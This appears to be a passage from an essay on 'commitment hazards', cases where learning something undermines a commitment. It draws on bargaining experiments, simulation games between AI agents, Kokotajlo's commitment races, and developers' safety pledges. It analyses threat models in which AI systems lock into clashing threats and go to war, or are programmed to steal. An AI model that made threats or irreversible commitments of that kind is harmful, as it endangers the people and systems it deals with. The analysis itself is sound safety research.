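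The 15-point gap between B players who looked and those who did not may overstate the harm, because players chose whether to look, and more of them looked in the early rounds, when everyone was less experienced. Comparing whole versions of the game avoids this problem. B players averaged about 42 points across all rounds of the visible version, against 34.6 in the version where they always saw the demand. A players averaged about 46 and 48.9, respectively. So the chance to remain visibly ignorant raised B's average by roughly 7 points and lowered A's by roughly 3. A gained less than half of what B lost by knowing, and the rest was lost in failed deals.

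In another experiment, players could be ignorant of the game itself, as in Osborne's example, rather than of the other player's move. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, showed pairs of subjects two possible games. Each person chose whether to find out, at no cost, which one they were about to play, and their partner learned of that choice before play began. In one condition the players' interests coincided in both games, in another they conflicted in both, and in a third they coincided in one game and conflicted in the other. Kandel and colleagues found that the pattern of refusals fitted what rational players would do, and that people recognised that turning down information could lead a partner to cooperate more. The opening rounds in Copenhagen suggest that people do not always recognise this quickly.

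### One person over time

After defining commitment hazards, Bostrom adds in brackets that they can also arise for a single agent, "as we shall see later". He never returns to the point under that name. He comes closest in his discussion of temptation, where a vivid description of a fine wine harms a recovering alcoholic, and in a remark that someone who expects to become susceptible to dangerous illusions should first have himself tied to the mast. The alcoholic fits the definition fairly well, since the description weakens his resolve not to drink. But Bostrom puts the case under irrationality and error, and it depends on a craving. Tying a sailor to the mast restricts what he can do, not what he can hear.

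Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, give a better account of the single-agent case. They study a person whose preferences change over time, so she makes plans she will later want to break. She has to decide whether to consume something that may harm her in the future, and can find out for free how harmful it is. If she cannot bind her later self, she may rationally stop learning before she knows the answer.

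Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 10 units of pleasure and later does either 12 or 32 units of harm, with equal probability. When she plans for tomorrow, she wants to abstain, because the harm exceeds the pleasure either way. But once the cigarette is in her hand, she counts future harm at half its size. If she doesn't know which figure is right, she expects 22 units of harm, counts it as 11, and abstains. If she knows the figure is 12, she counts it as 6 and smokes, for a net loss of 2. If she knows it is 32, she counts it as 16 and still abstains. Judged by her preferences today, learning the figure can only make her worse off, by 1 unit on average.

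One difficulty is that tomorrow's smoker may look up the answer herself. Looking is worth 2 units to her on average, since there is an even chance that she will get to enjoy a cigarette she values at 4. But if the answer is 12, she will also smoke on later occasions, and from her point of view tomorrow, each of those makes her worse off by half a unit on average. If she expects more than four further occasions and never knows which will be the last, it can be best for her not to look, provided she trusts her later selves not to look either. If she knew which cigarette would be the last, this restraint would break down, much as cooperation does in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Carrillo and Mariotti prove more generally that, in their model, every outcome involving strategic ignorance is better for all of the person's successive selves than the outcome in which she learns everything.

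No opponent needs to observe anything here, so two of the three conditions for harm in games are not needed. The information does harm if it would change a later choice in a way the person now opposes. Good's proof also fails for a different reason. It assumes that the person who acts on the information wants the same things as the person who decided to collect it, but the smoker today and the smoker tomorrow disagree about how much the future matters.

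Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker turns down free information about her health in order to abstain, but people also avoid such information so that they can indulge. *Strategic self-ignorance* (2016) reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which diners could find out for free how many calories their food contained. Some 58% chose not to, and among those at risk this ignorance led to significantly higher calorie consumption. The study's explanation is that people who favour the present over the future avoid such facts so that they can enjoy themselves without guilt. Knowing the calorie count would have strengthened these diners' resolve.

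## AI agents, AI developers and decisions about disclosure

Human bargainers can usually keep their plans private, but an AI agent may not be able to, because anyone with a copy of its code can run it and watch what it does. This makes it easier for an opponent to predict the agent, but also to learn something that leaves the opponent worse off. Research on such agents describes commitment hazards without using Bostrom's term. Game theorists write about the negative value of information, and writers on AI risk use the term "commitment races".

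### Simulating the other player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies simulation games, in which one player can give up some payoff to learn in advance exactly what the other will do. Its "commitment game" shows how having this option can hurt a player. The row player can simulate and gets the first payoff in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
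|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player expects Left, plays Down and gets 2. Now suppose the row player is sure to simulate. The row player will see the column player's choice and respond to Left with Down, which gives the column player 1, or to Right with Up, which gives the column player 2. The column player therefore picks Right, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

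As in Osborne's example, the row player could not credibly promise to ignore the information, because if the other player chooses Right, the row player gets 0 from Down and 1 from Up. This is a commitment hazard in the narrow sense, because the information harms the player who learns it.

The loss is certain only if someone subsidises simulation, so that the row player gains by using it every time. If simulation is free or has a low cost, the original outcome is still an equilibrium, but there is also a worse one. In the worse equilibrium at a cost of 0.1, for example, the row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, the column player chooses Right 95% of the time, and the row player averages 0.95. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has simulated always picks the best response, and they acknowledge that this limits their results.

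Simulation can also help both players. In another of their examples, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company split a $50,000 profit, but the company could program it to take the whole $150,000. She expects theft and refuses. If she can test the AI's code for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing, while the company programs the theft only 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that cheap enough simulation can benefit both players in this way whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

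In both games, simulation lets the *simulated* player commit. This helps Alice, because the company wants to commit to honesty, but hurts the row player, because the column player wants to commit to Right.

Simulation can also hurt both sides. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a startup, and one of them would protect the money with a four-letter password. The other could steal it by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send her to prison. He can trust her not to try because she doesn't know the password. If she could easily simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money, so he would refuse to start the business with her.

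These results assume that a simulation predicts even an agent's random choices. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, consider a simulator who learns only the probabilities of those choices. In their trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if a robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it steals. Once she has paid for a simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time, so its owner has no reason to make it cooperate much more often than that. But at that rate she barely breaks even and cannot recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate and the deal fails. The deal becomes possible again if she can entrust the robot with only part of the money, because its owner must then make it cooperate about 88% of the time to win her full trust.

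A randomly chosen password would be safe from this weaker kind of simulation, but the row player in the commitment game would be even worse off. The column player could choose Left just under a third of the time, as often as possible without making the row player switch from Up to Down. A row player who was sure to simulate would then average about 0.67 instead of 1.

An AI adviser can create the same problem for someone it is trying to help. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), a defender can guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, or decline to guess. A wrong guess gives her a payoff of −10, so without advice she declines, and the attacker makes a move that leaves her with 3. If the attacker knows that an AI will privately tell her the answer, he expects her to guess correctly and switches to a move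 that leaves her with 2. Mattsson and colleagues connect this to Schelling's point that information can have negative value. She would still get 3 if the AI had committed in advance to reveal nothing. A nonbinding promise of silence would not work, because once the AI knows the answer, telling her always helps her.

In open-source games, both sides submit programs that can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language-model agents already write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to programs that can read only part of each other's code. Each side in these games may both simulate the other and be simulated, so each has to consider what it should learn and what it should commit to beforehand.

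### Commitment races

An agent that will give in to any commitment it learns about has a reason to make its own commitment first. Daniel Kokotajlo describes the resulting race in *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post about agents that choose only by expected consequences. He calls these agents bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect to benefit, and cowards, because they give in whenever they expect to benefit. Each party in the race gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, even if they committed earlier. An agent that commits on Tuesday without knowing that a rival committed on Monday has not given in to the rival's commitment.

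This rewards agents for committing while they know little, and two early commitments may clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely but use different standards to judge whether a demand is fair. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose system A can gain up to 50 without reducing system B's gain of 100, and each further unit A gains, up to 100, reduces B's gain by two. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If B insists on the first and A on the second, each sees the other as a bully. When they meet years later and discover the difference, their commitments lock them into war.

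Kokotajlo presents this as a serious possibility rather than the default outcome, and the argument rests on thought experiments. He answers three objections:

- **Sensible agents would see the disaster coming.** He replies that the pressure to commit early may act on them before they have thought enough to see it.
- **Costly threats are fairly rare among people.** A program may be able to bind itself just by altering its code, he says, and it may have less reason to fear for its reputation or to expect retaliation.
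- **An AI foolish enough to rush into this would fall for many other bad arguments, and so be harmless.** He hopes so but would not count on it.

The first reply seems the most important, since the other two matter little if agents can take their time. A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that they can. An agent needs to commit before it examines the other side's commitment, but it can delay examining it and think for as long as it likes, so both sides can choose moderate demands.

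The post gives the example of two agents dividing a pie. If each claims 49%, there is no conflict. If each claims 51%, they can follow a rule that punishes the excess in proportion. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so a small misjudgment wastes 6% of the pie instead of starting a war.

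Within days the post's author added two notes that withdraw much of the title's claim that a superintelligence could easily solve the problem. In the first, the author concedes that an agent might be unable to think about its own commitment without imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The second describes a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could benefit from making an exception for opponents who became immovable before they knew that the exception existed, since yielding to them would not encourage others. But if agents make that exception, becoming immovable early is advantageous again. The author still thinks the method could keep small overlaps from escalating, which is a much weaker claim than the title's.

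Another proposal is never to give in to threats, so that making them is pointless. A reply in the online discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that the threatener may have committed to the threat earlier, when it expected a different policy.

### Making a clash less costly

Some researchers accept that commitments may clash and try to limit the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

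In one version, the two AIs keep their demands of 60% but agree that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Suppose they are evenly matched and a real war would destroy half of a resource worth 100. Each could expect 25 from a real war and 50 from a simulated one. They don't need to agree on what is fair.

Another version is a surrogate goal. An agent builds a successor that cares about something new slightly more than about the original goal, so that an opponent will threaten the new thing instead. If the opponent carries out the threat, the original goal is unharmed.

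The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that agents may still refuse safe Pareto improvements. An agent that expects a clash to do little damage may demand more, as an insured driver may take less care, so its opponent may refuse to take part. Agents may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which creates a new bargaining problem. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, and show that in some settings it is computationally hard to decide whether such an improvement exists.

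An early decision by developers could also rule these methods out. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war had left no humans to give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. These tests address Kokotajlo's worry fairly directly, although a model's answers may reveal little about what a more capable system would do under pressure.

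### Developers' pledges and races

AI developers face a related problem when they pledge to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready. Suppose a developer that waits loses 20 units if a rival releases first and nothing otherwise, while breaking the pledge would lose it 5 units in reputation. If it knows only that there is a 20% chance of the rival releasing first, it expects to lose 4 by waiting, so it keeps its word. If it learns that the rival is about to release, it will lose 20 by waiting, so it breaks the pledge.

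Knowing whether the rival is close weakens the developer's pledge, but it also cuts the developer's expected loss from 4 to 1, because the developer can now break the pledge only when the rival is close. The harm comes from how others who relied on the pledge react. Suppose another developer had also agreed to hold back, and abandons the agreement when it hears that the first is now watching the rival closely. If the first developer valued that cooperation at more than 3, it would have been better off not watching.

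A developer can avoid some of this by writing the exception into the pledge. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. News of such a release would not undo a pledge that already provides for it. But the pledge gives outsiders less assurance from the start, especially if the company itself judges whether the condition has been met.

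Knowledge of a rival's progress can also be dangerous when nobody has pledged anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models an AI race between teams that differ in capability and choose how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster.

A simplified version with two teams shows how information can raise the risk of disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3. Full safety reduces a team's speed by 1 point, and each tenth of a point it regains by skipping precautions adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Each team cares only about winning without a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, skipping precautions improves a team's chance of winning too little to justify the risk, so both choose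 full safety. If both capabilities are public, a team that leads by 0.4 gives up only 0.4 points of speed for safety, because if it gave up more, its rival could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The risk of disaster is then 60%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 30%, compared with zero when the teams know neither capability.

The information in this example changes the teams' incentives without undoing a commitment, so it is not a commitment hazard. The difference matters for policy because an enforceable safety standard would remove the danger here even if every team knew the others' capabilities, so those capabilities would not need to be kept secret.

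### Reassuring a rival state

A pledge is sometimes hard to believe because the country receiving it knows too little. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a future in which the United States may develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A country that feared this might start a preventive war.

The United States could make such a war less likely by giving its adversaries evidence of peaceful intentions, or by changing its own options so that attacking them would be unattractive or impossible. Public promises do a little of both, since breaking them would damage the country's reputation. But a promise reassures adversaries only if the harm from breaking it would outweigh what even an aggressive U.S. government could hope to gain, and overwhelming power might offer enormous gains. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

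The paper adds that evidence of how the United States behaves today may not show how it would behave with far more power, and that its leaders or their aims may change. Both problems make it risky to rely on good intentions alone. Measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible could be more reassuring, but some depend on technology that does not yet exist.

An adversary's uncertainty can help keep the peace. Suppose the adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then attack. The combined risk is 10%, so an adversary that would go to war only at a risk above 15% stays at peace. Proof that the United States was certain to get the advantage would raise the risk to 40%, and American diplomats would then have to persuade the adversary that the chance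 of an attack was below 15%. Evidence about capabilities can therefore make a pledge of restraint inadequate, even if evidence about intentions has made it more believable.

### Choosing what to learn and disclose

Bostrom writes that "in many cases, the best response is no response" to information hazards. He thinks people may invest too little in gathering and sharing information, even allowing for its harms, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. This is a reasonable starting point for commitment hazards too. A shopkeeper who never opens her post avoids the racketeer's demand but also misses a warning from the police. In the example of the developer's pledge, watching the rival was worth 3, so the developer should accept the hazard unless the lost cooperation would be worth more than 3.

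Declining to learn makes more sense when the information has few other uses and the other side can see the refusal, as in the Copenhagen bargaining experiment. Bostrom mentions investing less in discovering certain kinds of information as an alternative to censorship or secrecy. An AI agent might limit what it learns through an auditable instruction not to simulate its opponent. A developer would find it harder to prove that it was not watching its rivals, and if it did stop watching them, it could miss signs that a race was becoming dangerous. Officials could also use the argument for declining to learn to avoid inconvenient facts. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

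Someone who commits before learning a piece of information can still use it for other purposes. In the commitment game, the row player could commit to Down and then simulate as often as it liked. But she has to choose the commitment without that information, and may be unable to correct it if she has misjudged the situation. The two AIs that each demanded 60% made this mistake. Exceptions and limited penalties reduce the danger, though the other side could exploit each exception.

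Disclosure helps most when someone has already made a commitment that others would respond to favourably. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) shows that a player can steer an opponent by truthfully revealing a few of its committed moves, because each revealed move rules out possibilities the opponent would otherwise have to consider. Bostrom recommends more information where the danger comes from partial information, as with some ideologies and some markets, but he does not extend this advice to commitment hazards.

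Once others expect disclosure, they can also draw conclusions from silence. In a second example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who cannot tell which makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that knows her strength and wants to help her will reveal it when she is strong. The attacker then leaves her alone, and her payoff is 3. But he now takes silence to mean that she is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves her with −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, and she could have avoided this loss only by committing the AI to silence before it learned her strength.
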